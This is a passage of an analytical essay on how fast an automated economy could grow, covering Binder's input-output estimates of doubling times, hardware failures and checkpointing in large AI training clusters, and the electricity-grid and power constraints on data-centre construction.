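| Dysprosium (heat-resistant magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium (some hydrogen equipment) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

These increases would barely slow growth at first, because mining is a small part of the economy and steel is by far the most important metal. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much equipment per tonne, the growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780.

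Copper looks like a more serious constraint after a few doublings. People have mined about 800 million tonnes in all of history, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy ten times larger, built the same way, would need another 7,200 million. Binder puts the total resource at 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes, including undiscovered deposits. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy. So the tenfold economy would have to replace much of its copper, most obviously with aluminium, which is extremely abundant and already used in most overhead power lines. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

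Dysprosium is harder to supply because it occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. A mine has to process 50 to 100 times as much other material, which may not be needed. Magnets without rare earths are available, but they store about a tenth as much energy.

Oil would run short much sooner than metals. Doubling the world's buildings and machines by present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. A fivefold increase would take more oil than remains. Coal and gas could last longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

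Switching to clean electricity slows growth somewhat. With round-the-clock shifts and no construction delays, Binder's modeled economy doubles in about 11 months on today's mix of fuels, 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar power with batteries, at the costs expected for 2030. The solar figure assumes four hours of storage, and Binder has agreed with a reader that this is not enough.

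### Waiting for construction

A half-built factory produces nothing, but it ties up steel and machinery that could have been making something else. This matters more the faster the economy grows. Binder shows why with a simple case, in which machinery makes new machinery at a yearly rate a, and each new machine spends L years in construction or transport before it starts work:

g = a × e^(−gL)

The machines that start work today come from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If a = 1 and there is no wait, the economy doubles in about eight months. With a three-year wait, the growth rate is 0.35 and doubling takes two years. Making every machine ten times as productive would then shorten the doubling time only to ten months, because new machines would still take three years to start work.

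So doubling can take less than three years even when construction takes three. Davidson used this point to answer a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* who argued that mines would limit the pace of growth. A new mine usually takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible plan, nearly two years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years to build. Davidson replied that robots could double every year if builders opened eight times as many mines every three years. That could work for deposits that geologists have already found, if builders start the mines three years before anyone needs the ore, but it would not shorten exploration.

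In Binder's full model, the effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so the average wait was under three months. An American chip factory takes 38 months, so the average wait is 19 months. If every building in the economy took that long, Binder's figures imply a growth rate of about 0.5 per year and a doubling time of around 17 months. Slow construction alone therefore does not prevent very fast growth, as long as builders can start enough projects at once.

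Binder's construction times include the time it takes to make a turbine or a transformer but not the time the buyer waits in the queue, which matters a great deal today. The most optimistic case also removes all time spent on permits. Ignoring queues makes sense for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but during the first few years of a boom, the queue might be most of the wait.

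### Starting from today's economy

The present economy is a poor starting point for building more machines because it makes plenty of consumer goods and services, but few machine tools and hardly any capable robots. Binder modelled the change with a 71-sector version of the tables. Electricity generation, which grows slowly because power plants need so much capital, would double about four years after full automation and again two years later.

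Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use and houses can't be turned into steel mills. The amount invested at the start makes less difference than one might expect, because once the new industries can supply themselves, most of their growth comes from their own output. In a simplified version of the model, putting 13% of national output into robot industries doubles total output in about five years, while putting in 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

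People would also want to consume some of what the machines made. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods to consumers. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Davidson acknowledges that if this continued, doublings would take five times as long as Forethought estimated. Binder expects much higher investment because countries would be competing. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one of them reinvested only half, the other would produce about twice as much as it after two years.

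Even under these assumptions, the physical world would change little during a year-long software takeoff. Binder finds that electricity generation could not double within the first two years after full automation, even if people consumed no more than they do now and all remaining output went into growth.

### Machines for an economy in a hurry

Companies chose their present methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Different methods would suit an economy of robots, and Binder estimates that such an economy could double in four to eight months using existing or past methods.

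The safest gain comes from dropping what only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Together with faster construction, this raises the growth rate to 0.88, so the economy doubles in a little over nine months. Using machines that are cheaper to make but wear out quickly also speeds growth. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so the machine's last 20 years add almost nothing to growth. How flimsy a useful machine can be is an engineering question, and Binder admits that the upper estimates may be unrealistic.

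Older production methods could help too. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is a good trade when labour is nearly free. Binder calculates that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing people with equipment.

A commenter on the series had done a similar calculation for a single machine shop and got a doubling time of five weeks, mostly by making everything a fifth of the usual size. Many processes run faster at smaller scales, which is also the basic argument for nanotechnology. But ovens and electric motors are exceptions, and an economy of small machines would eventually have to build full-sized goods.

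### Energy payback time

Energy sets a separate limit on how fast machines can multiply. The energy payback time of a solar panel or power station is how long it takes to generate as much energy as went into making it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day pays back in ten days. If an economy runs only on such panels, then

maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

The shortest possible doubling time is ln 2, or about 0.69, times the payback time. It is shorter than the payback time because the first energy a panel generates can go into making the next panel. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cited payback times of one to four years for solar panels and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. But with a payback time of one year, the limit is about eight months, although storage and the factory's construction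 would add to it.

Binder estimates that solar power built by present methods takes 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, counting its whole supply chain. That alone would limit growth to a continuous rate of 0.64 a year. Including the rest of the economy lowers the limit to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months. The same economy could grow at 1.15 a year if it ran on today's mix of fuels.

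Today's solar panels are heavy because buyers want them to last 25 years. Binder designed a minimal system that only has to last one year. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, rolled out over the ground and held down with steel staples. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so the film generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours. Including power lines, converters and batteries raises this to 10.4 days for a whole system with 1,000 kilometres of transmission and overnight storage.

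The factories that make it also take energy to build. A fast-growing economy has to recover that energy quickly, because most of its factories are new. For this system,

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Setting g to 1 ÷ payback time gives a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, a payback time of just under 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days of transport between each step in the supply chain, Binder gets doubling times of between ten days and a month.

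Several parts of this system do not exist at the necessary scale. The film uses two stacked layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency, but nobody mass-produces them, and the design needs them to survive a year outdoors under very thin protection. The batteries store energy by rusting iron and turning the rust back into metal. They need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The design also assumes a large number of robots to make and install everything. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out before the panels supplied 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use. However, iodine can also come from seawater, and other perovskites might do without caesium.

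If energy were free and everything else stayed as it is in Binder's tables, the whole economy would still take about five and a half months to double, not two weeks. Its growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The minimal design is a good argument that energy need not be the bottleneck in an advanced robot economy, but Binder leaves open whether chips, vehicles and robots, with their long supply chains, could multiply nearly as fast.

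Nanotechnology would face some of the same limits. Its batteries would still depend on the strength of chemical bonds, and its power lines would still lose energy over distance. Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days on energy grounds for machines so small and local that they need neither batteries nor power lines. Nobody has shown how to build such machines.

### Chips and other scarce parts

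The most serious objection concerns leading-edge chips. One reader of the series argued that doubling chip production every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, because the industry is extremely complicated and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, even under pessimistic assumptions, and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more factories at once. However, Binder had not examined the industry in detail and granted that a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck.

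The data make that quite likely. Binder uses 398 industries, but the figures for how much equipment each one needs come from only about 70 broader groups, so a chip factory gets the same ratio of equipment to output as much simpler electronics plants. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so a machine that Americans can buy only from abroad counts as though ordinary American machinery makers could produce it.

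Binder found that coarser tables give slightly lower growth rates because they blend fast-growing industries with slow ones, so more detailed tables might raise the estimate again. But they would still record only a part's price and quantity, and would not show when only one company knows how to make it. As Hanson pointed out about manufacturing, if a firm cannot fully explain how it achieves its quality, a larger budget will not immediately produce a second firm like it. An economy short of advanced chips could instead use more of the older kinds, which would require more electricity and factories but whose production might be much easier to expand.

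### Tasks, rules and demand

The whole calculation assumes that machines can do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and power supply. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, since Binder's series itself describes full automation as a question about technology that cannot be answered from the tables.

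Binder argues that a few unautomated tasks would only delay the limit. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. The argument works if the freed workers can learn the remaining task and live near enough to do it, but it would fail for a task that only a few thousand specialists can do, such as installing the machines in a chip factory.

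Governments might refuse to allow such growth. Binder thinks at least one would agree to it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and a two-year head start would mean four times the production. This is a strong reason to doubt that a permanent worldwide ban would last without enforcement, but a weaker reason to rule out ordinary delay. A country that allowed the robots would still need ore, chips and machine tools from countries that might not sell them, and building its own supply of each would take time.

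Readers have also asked who would buy all the output. Demand could last for quite a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, or over three doublings. After that, growth would need some other purpose. One reader suggested arms races, which have no natural end, and another thought it odd to treat them as a normal extension of the economy. Factories can keep building factories without consumers, but only if their owners want more factories.

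## Operating records: hardware faults in large computing clusters

Robots and machine tools break, and so do the computers that would run them. Training an AI system is unusually sensitive to breakdowns because tens of thousands of chips work in sync. Each chip processes its share of the data for some seconds, then the chips combine their results and all start the next step. If one fails, the others normally have to stop.

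### What breaks, and how often

Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,384 chips for 54 days. There were 419 failures, or about one every three hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts this into a rate for a single chip:

16,384 chips × 1,296 hours ÷ 419 failures ≈ 50,000 hours per failure

At an average of one failure per chip in nearly six years, the owner of a single chip might never see it fail. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every half hour, and a cluster of a million has one every three minutes.

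Hardware faults often occur outside the circuits that do the calculating. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the interruptions in a later Meta job that used about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78% of them. The memory attached to the AI chips caused 23% of all interruptions, and drives and other devices connected inside the servers caused 18%. Faulty calculation by the chips caused 7%, about the same as software bugs, and network switches and cables caused 5%.

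This job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, that is one per 83,000 chip-hours, clearly better than Llama 3's training run. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the figure at 18 minutes and don't explain the difference. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, so its longer and more complicated network may be part of the reason.

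*MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first link failure in less than half an hour, even if each link between a server and its network switch lasted five years on average. Other network faults only slow the data down. Slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, and one slow link can hold up every chip that is waiting for its data.

A failure in these records is an interruption, and it is not always caused by a broken part. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance.

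### Saving progress

Engineers limit the damage by checkpointing, which means saving the state of the training job so that it can resume from there after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work. If C is the time one save takes, M is the average time between failures and t is the interval between saves, then

share of time lost = C ÷ t + t ÷ 2M

Here C ÷ t is the time spent saving. The other term is repeated work, since a failure destroys half an interval's progress on average. The total is smallest when

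t = √(2CM)

and the share of time lost is then √(2C ÷ M).

| Chips | Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 10 seconds | 190 seconds | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 1 second | 19 seconds | 10% |

Saving ten times faster makes up for having ten times as many chips, and that speedup looks achievable. Epoch AI estimates that Meta needed about 2.4 seconds to save Llama 3 to central storage, and that sending four copies to the memory of other chips in the cluster would take 0.32 seconds. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps its backups on other machines in the same job. It saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%.

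Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It calculates that, for a model the size of Llama 3, saving to storage would take as long as the time between failures in a cluster of about 70 million chips. Saving to other chips' memory would reach that point at 560 million. Training would nearly stop at those sizes, so the practical limits are much lower. By the formula above, losses reach 10% at about 360,000 chips if each save takes 2.5 seconds, and at 2.8 million if each takes 0.32 seconds. But a company with millions of chips would train a larger model, and the network capacity for saving it would grow with the cluster. On that basis, Epoch AI puts the limit at 94 billion chips or more.

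The conclusion assumes that each chip keeps failing about once every 50,000 hours, that models grow with clusters in a standard proportion, that failures are independent, and that spare servers are ready to take over. The formula also leaves out the time needed to restart, which has turned out to be greater than the time spent saving checkpoints.

### Restarting a hundred thousand chips

After a failure, the operator has to find a replacement server, reconnect the network, load the saved state and start the first training step. Some of this takes longer in a larger cluster. At Meta, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes. With a ten-minute restart and a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would train for eight minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time.

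Meta's solution is to divide the cluster into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the other 11 carry on. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises useful time to 80%, counting a three-minute stall for the whole cluster at each failure. In their one full-size trial, however, the whole cluster stalled for about three minutes when a group dropped out and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With both stalls counted, useful time would be about 72%. The 80% is plausible if two fixes made after the trial work as expected.

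*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes hardware interruptions several times an hour during training on Google's own AI chips. Each interruption delays training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under an older method. The job then continues at about 97% of full speed while the failed part recovers.

| Report | Chips | Time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|
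| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Google, 2025 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, 2026, restarting everything | about 100,000 | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, 2026, restarting one group | about 100,000 | 80% (calculated) |

The companies define useful work slightly differently, but hardware faults clearly waste little computing time at today's usual cluster sizes. With a million chips, the loss would depend mostly on how long each failure stops the healthy chips. If a failure occurred every three minutes and a group of 8,192 chips took ten minutes to restart, only three or four of the 122 groups would be out at any moment, or about 3% of the cluster. But if each failure also stalled all the other groups for 90 seconds, half the time would be lost. Cutting the stall to 20 seconds would reduce that to 11%.

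Hardware faults disrupt less work when a finished AI system is running than when one is being trained. Copies working on separate tasks do not have to wait for each other, so a failed chip stops only the copies using it.

Hardware design also helps. A cluster of Google's Ironwood chips has 9,216 chips and 2,304 host computers. If each host worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would be working at once only about 10% of the time. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain that Google wires the chips into blocks of 64 and connects the blocks through switches whose tiny movable mirrors can redirect light signals to a spare block in milliseconds. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 of the 144 blocks, leaving 16 spares.

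### Wrong answers without warning

All of this works only if someone notices the fault. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result with no error message. The job keeps running, the wrong result spreads to other chips when they combine their work, and the next checkpoint may save the corrupted data.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, looked for silent corruption during 35 million chip-hours of training at ByteDance. They found 18 incidents on 13 chips, or one per 1.9 million chip-hours. At that rate, a 10,000-chip cluster would have one about every eight days, in line with Google's expectation in *Gemini* (2023) that silent corruption would affect its training every week or two. A million-chip cluster would have one about every two hours.

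Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so older counts may be too low. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) mentions one such count, of six incidents in Meta's Llama 3 run.

Testing chips before use does not solve the problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 faulty chips from ByteDance's clusters. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service, but 40% appeared around a year afterwards, probably because heavy use had slowly changed the circuits' electrical resistance. Some chips failed every time they repeated the work that had exposed the fault, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Many failed only with particular operations and numbers, so standard tests missed more than 60% of them.

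In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. Several suddenly got much worse, each at a different point, while others ran normally. A software bug would usually have appeared in the same place each time. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a bug before they suspect the hardware, but ByteDance's automated diagnosis now takes less than an hour. Much of the delay comes from working out what went wrong, so better thinking can save a lot of time.

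The errors vary in how much harm they do. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that a model's training score can stay about the same while its internal numbers drift away from the correct ones. At Meta, a fault made 32 numbers out of two trillion jump by more than ten million. Meta's engineers took several hours to several days to trace faults of this kind.

The most direct check is to repeat the calculation. While training Gemini 2.5, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because something looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats, or about one step in 6,700 overall, revealed real corruption. Lei and colleagues use a check that needs less computation. When a chip multiplies two grids of numbers, a much shorter calculation can also give the sum of each row in the answer. If the two sums differ by more than rounding would explain, the system repeats part of the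 multiplication during an idle moment. This and similar checks slowed training by 0.86%, and other methods later found only one faulty chip that these checks had missed.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann showed in 1956 that engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, as long as each part fails rarely enough and the failures are independent. As with quick laboratory tests, the basic method is to take the majority answer from several attempts. If each of three parts is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

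3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 calculations. The part that counts the votes can fail too, so von Neumann's design duplicated that as well.

Running every computation three times would take three times as many chips, which is more than AI developers want to pay for. Meta uses voting only to locate a fault after a check that takes less computation has detected a possible problem. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how the chips in one server then run the same work, and the system removes the server if one chip's result differs from all the others. The same tests, run before servers join the training job, catch more than twice as many corruption faults as the chip maker's own tool.

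Von Neumann's result is a strong reason to think that ordinary breakdowns do not limit the size of a computing system. Adding more copies can make the risk of failure arbitrarily small, but only as long as the copies fail independently.

### Faults that strike everything at once

Suppose a company keeps its AI system at several sites, and each site has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing two given sites in the same year is one in 10,000, and the chance of losing three is one in a million. But if a tenth of each site's risk comes from events that hit every site, the chance of losing them all is at least one in 1,000, however many sites there are.

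The fastest checkpoints are held in the chips' memory, so a power cut across a site erases every copy there. Epoch AI excludes earthquakes, hurricanes, power cuts and fires from its calculation and notes that protecting against them requires slower saves to storage elsewhere. Those saves would preserve the work, but if a fire destroyed the chips, the owner would still have to wait for new ones.

A solar storm can affect a much larger area by driving currents through long power lines. In 1989, one blacked out most of Quebec for about nine hours. Spreading sites across continents would reduce the risk, though a severe enough storm could disrupt several grids at once.

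Placing servers far apart does not protect them from a shared design flaw. A firmware bug in some of Meta's storage drives stopped them from saving new data. Meta's systems handled the fault by detecting and removing the affected servers. If the same bug had struck every drive on a fixed date, spare servers with the same drives would have failed too. Chips installed together and used equally heavily may also wear out at around the same time.

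Buying from several makers reduces this risk but introduces new kinds of failure, as Meta found when it added AMD chips to a cluster that had used only NVIDIA's. The rate of training failures has since fallen to less than half its peak. Using the same software everywhere carries the same risk as buying from one maker. If copies of one AI system maintained every site, they could all make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not reveal it.

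### Power swings

Training itself creates a shared source of faults, because the chips work in step and their demand for electricity rises and falls together. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists, describes the resulting damage to equipment. The head of one power company said half the demand of a gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds. Another executive said demand can briefly reach 1.5 times what the site was designed for.

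Several people told Bloomberg that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centres. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, and others said that operators had sometimes replaced batteries within months or weeks. The head of a company that supplies hydrogen for power-smoothing equipment said that turbines had cracked at small British sites. One unnamed person said that turbines had also cracked at Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis.

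Another unnamed person, who works in data-centre finance, said that investors expect sites to run around the clock but some run closer to 80% of the time. That would be 73 days of downtime a year, a much larger loss than chip failures cause at most of the clusters described above. A single anonymous estimate is weak evidence for the size of the loss, and several of the people quoted sell equipment that smooths power. The damage itself is better supported, because nearly all the specialists said the physical stress was evident.

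These faults cause delays but do not set a hard limit. Batteries, flywheels and capacitors can absorb the swings in power demand, but developers in a hurry have often installed too few of them. Operators can also keep demand steady by having the chips do pointless calculations, which wastes electricity. At a planned site in West Texas, the extra engineering needed to meet Microsoft's reliability requirement has delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028. Smoothing demand can also slow recovery from other faults. In Meta's full-size trial, software that prevents sudden changes in power added 45 seconds to the stall after a failure, though Meta has since found a way to avoid this.

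(Data centres can also disturb the grid that supplies them, for example by disconnecting suddenly.)

### Someone has to fit the spares

Spare servers can keep a cluster at full size indefinitely only if failed servers are replaced. Epoch AI considers a cluster of a million chips in 125,000 servers, with 20 servers failing every hour. If replacing a server takes a day, 480 spares are enough, or about 0.4% of the cluster. If replacements stopped arriving, the spares would run out in a day and the cluster would start to shrink.

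How fast a cluster shrank without repairs would depend on how many faults a restart could fix. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5% at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the supplier. If each failure permanently removed a machine, between 54% and 78% of the machines would still be working after a year. Software could make a great deal of progress in that time if the site's power and cooling equipment, which also needs repairs, lasted as long.

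## Construction records: electricity, grids and chip supply

Spare parts can keep a cluster at its present size, but AI companies want much larger ones. Five technology companies now invest more each year, mostly in data centres, than the whole world invests in oil and gas production, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation by Kauf (2026) for the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electricity and chips have been slower to arrive than the buildings, which have gone up quickly.

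### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power at once, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the rated power of each type of chip by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. Actual use is lower because the chips never all run at full power simultaneously.

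Most other estimates cover every data centre, including those that do no AI work. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives one. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) gives a forecast by the research firm Gartner, and Quartz (2026) reports two more, from 451 Research and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

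| Forecaster | What it measures | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity used by data centres worldwide | 485 terawatt-hours | 950 |
| Gartner | The same | 447 terawatt-hours | over 1,200 |
| 451 Research | Power that American data centres need from the grid | 61.8 gigawatts | 134.4 |
| EPRI | Data centres' share of American electricity | less than half the 2030 share | 9–17% |

The IEA's figure for 2025 equals an average of 55 gigawatts. 451 Research gives a higher number for the United States alone, probably because it counts the maximum power data centres might draw at once. The two worldwide forecasts differ mainly in annual growth, which is about 14% for the IEA and 22% for Gartner. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and chips have made the faster scenarios less likely before 2030, but that growth could be higher afterwards.

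*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites the insurance broker Howden's finding that power to American data centres has risen 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has risen 2% a year. But data centres took only about 5% of capacity in 2025, so their growth uses up just under 1% of the grid's capacity each year, about half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would reach nearly 11% of capacity by 2030, and their growth would then use up everything the grid added.

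### From request to connection

A skilled builder can finish a data centre in under a year, but 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that new power plants and lines to supply it could take a decade. Anyone who wants to connect a large site or a power plant first applies to the utility or grid operator. Engineers then study how the project would change power flows on nearby lines and whether those lines need upgrades. After that, somebody has to pay for the upgrades, get permits, order the equipment and install it.

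*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found a median of five years from request to operation for plants that opened in 2025. These waits are for power plants, but a data centre may depend on a new plant, and companies building data centres typically ask for power within two years.

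Getting equipment takes as long as the paperwork. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) reports that waits of more than five years are now common for large gas turbines, and that high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more. A builder can save time by ordering a transformer before the grid study is complete. But these transformers are made to order, so if the study goes badly, the builder may own one that no other project can use.

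Manufacturers could expand faster than they do. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, but Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, says an earlier bust has made the industry cautious. American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand for new ones collapsed. ABB, one of the largest makers of transformers, closed plants and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. A manufacturer that expands now could face the same problem if AI spending falls before its new factory has paid for itself.

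### Enough power, in the wrong place or at the wrong hour

Gillett argues that the American electricity shortage is mostly one of delivery rather than generation, meaning that power plants can produce enough electricity but the lines and transformers cannot carry it to customers. National averages fit this view. Epoch AI notes that American plants have a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts and produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. Some of the difference is solar panels at night, but much of it is plants that run only when demand is high.

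PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and Midwestern states, has less spare capacity on the hottest afternoons. At 7:55 on the morning of 22 July 2026, its customers were using about 100 gigawatts, well below its summer record of 166 gigawatts. Three weeks earlier, during a heat wave, PJM had expected to break that record and had permission to cut off data centres "as a last resort" (DiGangi 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). Its board later proposed a special auction to pay for more generating capacity (Howland 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

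PJM is short of generation for some hours of the year, while full power lines and slow grid connections can delay a new site in any season. A data centre that can switch off on hot afternoons avoids the generation shortage, but the lines and connections can still delay it.

### Building around the grid

The best-known way to avoid the wait is to burn gas on site. xAI's Colossus in Memphis used dozens of portable gas turbines, and the company says it built the site in 122 days. Epoch AI puts the typical time for a project of that size at two years, about 20 months longer, though the turbines were probably not the only reason for the difference.

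On-site gas generators have to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand without help from the grid. The IEA calculates that builders need 30–70% more generating capacity than the site uses, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. The extra expense can still be worthwhile. Epoch AI expected in 2024 that by 2030 the power equipment for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. On that basis, 70% more equipment would cost 28% as much as the chips. Chips that lose their value over five years lose a third of it in 20 months, so an owner who already had the chips would lose less by buying the extra equipment than by leaving them idle for that long.

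On-site gas power works less well as more people use it. Horton reports that even portable turbines now take longer to get, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is generally a faster route for data centres while turbines are scarce. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The turbines are also noisy and pollute the air, which gives neighbours a reason to object.

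Batteries can smooth demand and also carry a site through a brief power shortage. The IEA reports that one data-centre operator recently agreed to the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record. Batteries don't generate electricity, so the site still needs a supply to charge them. Supporters of off-grid data centres propose solar panels, which factories can make quickly. Horton accepts this for sites of about 100 megawatts, but argues that a gigawatt site would need the same slow-to-make transformers as the grid. A builder might get around that by powering a large site as ten separate blocks, though this would take a lot of land and some spare equipment in every block.

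Using less power at peak hours looks like the cheapest option. Some utilities offer provisional connections, which let them interrupt supply when the grid is under strain. PJM received permission to cut off data centres during the July heat wave, which is a blunter version of the same idea. A site that agrees to switch off for 100 hours a year in return for a connection one year earlier loses 1.1% of its computing time, and would need more than 80 years to lose as many hours as it gained. The trade gets worse as data centres make up more of the demand, because shortages would last longer and every site would have to switch off more often. Cutting use at peak hours also doesn't help a site whose local line is full all day.

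A company can also build in several regions and use the power available in each. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026 and six more American sites under construction, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The plan is for more than nine gigawatts by 2029. Epoch AI has also outlined a single ten-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Distant sites need costly, very fast data links, and each new region has its own politics and queue for grid connections. The IEA also notes that data centres in conflict zones have come under attack.

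A data centre in orbit would not have to wait for a grid connection or deal with neighbours. But a one-gigawatt computer in space would need about three square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, as well as the 0.7 square kilometres of radiator calculated earlier. Nobody has built anything close to that size in space. The owner would have to launch all of it, would still need the chips, and could not easily send someone to replace a failed server. For the next few years, building in orbit is a much less practical way to get around a transformer shortage than building in Texas.

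### When data centres leave the grid together

Data centres also make the grid harder to run. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. This small fault removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

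When a line develops a fault, switches disconnect it and then try to reconnect it, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, go away by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another fault, and there were six in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a fifteenth of a second, but during that time the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

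Data centres have batteries that take over during such a dip and switch back to the grid when the voltage recovers. Many also have a control that moves the whole site to backup power if it detects three dips within a minute, and the site stays there until a person reconnects it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. Voltage and frequency rose as a result, though not to dangerous levels. Grid operators had planned for a large power plant to shut down suddenly, but not for so many customers to disconnect at once.

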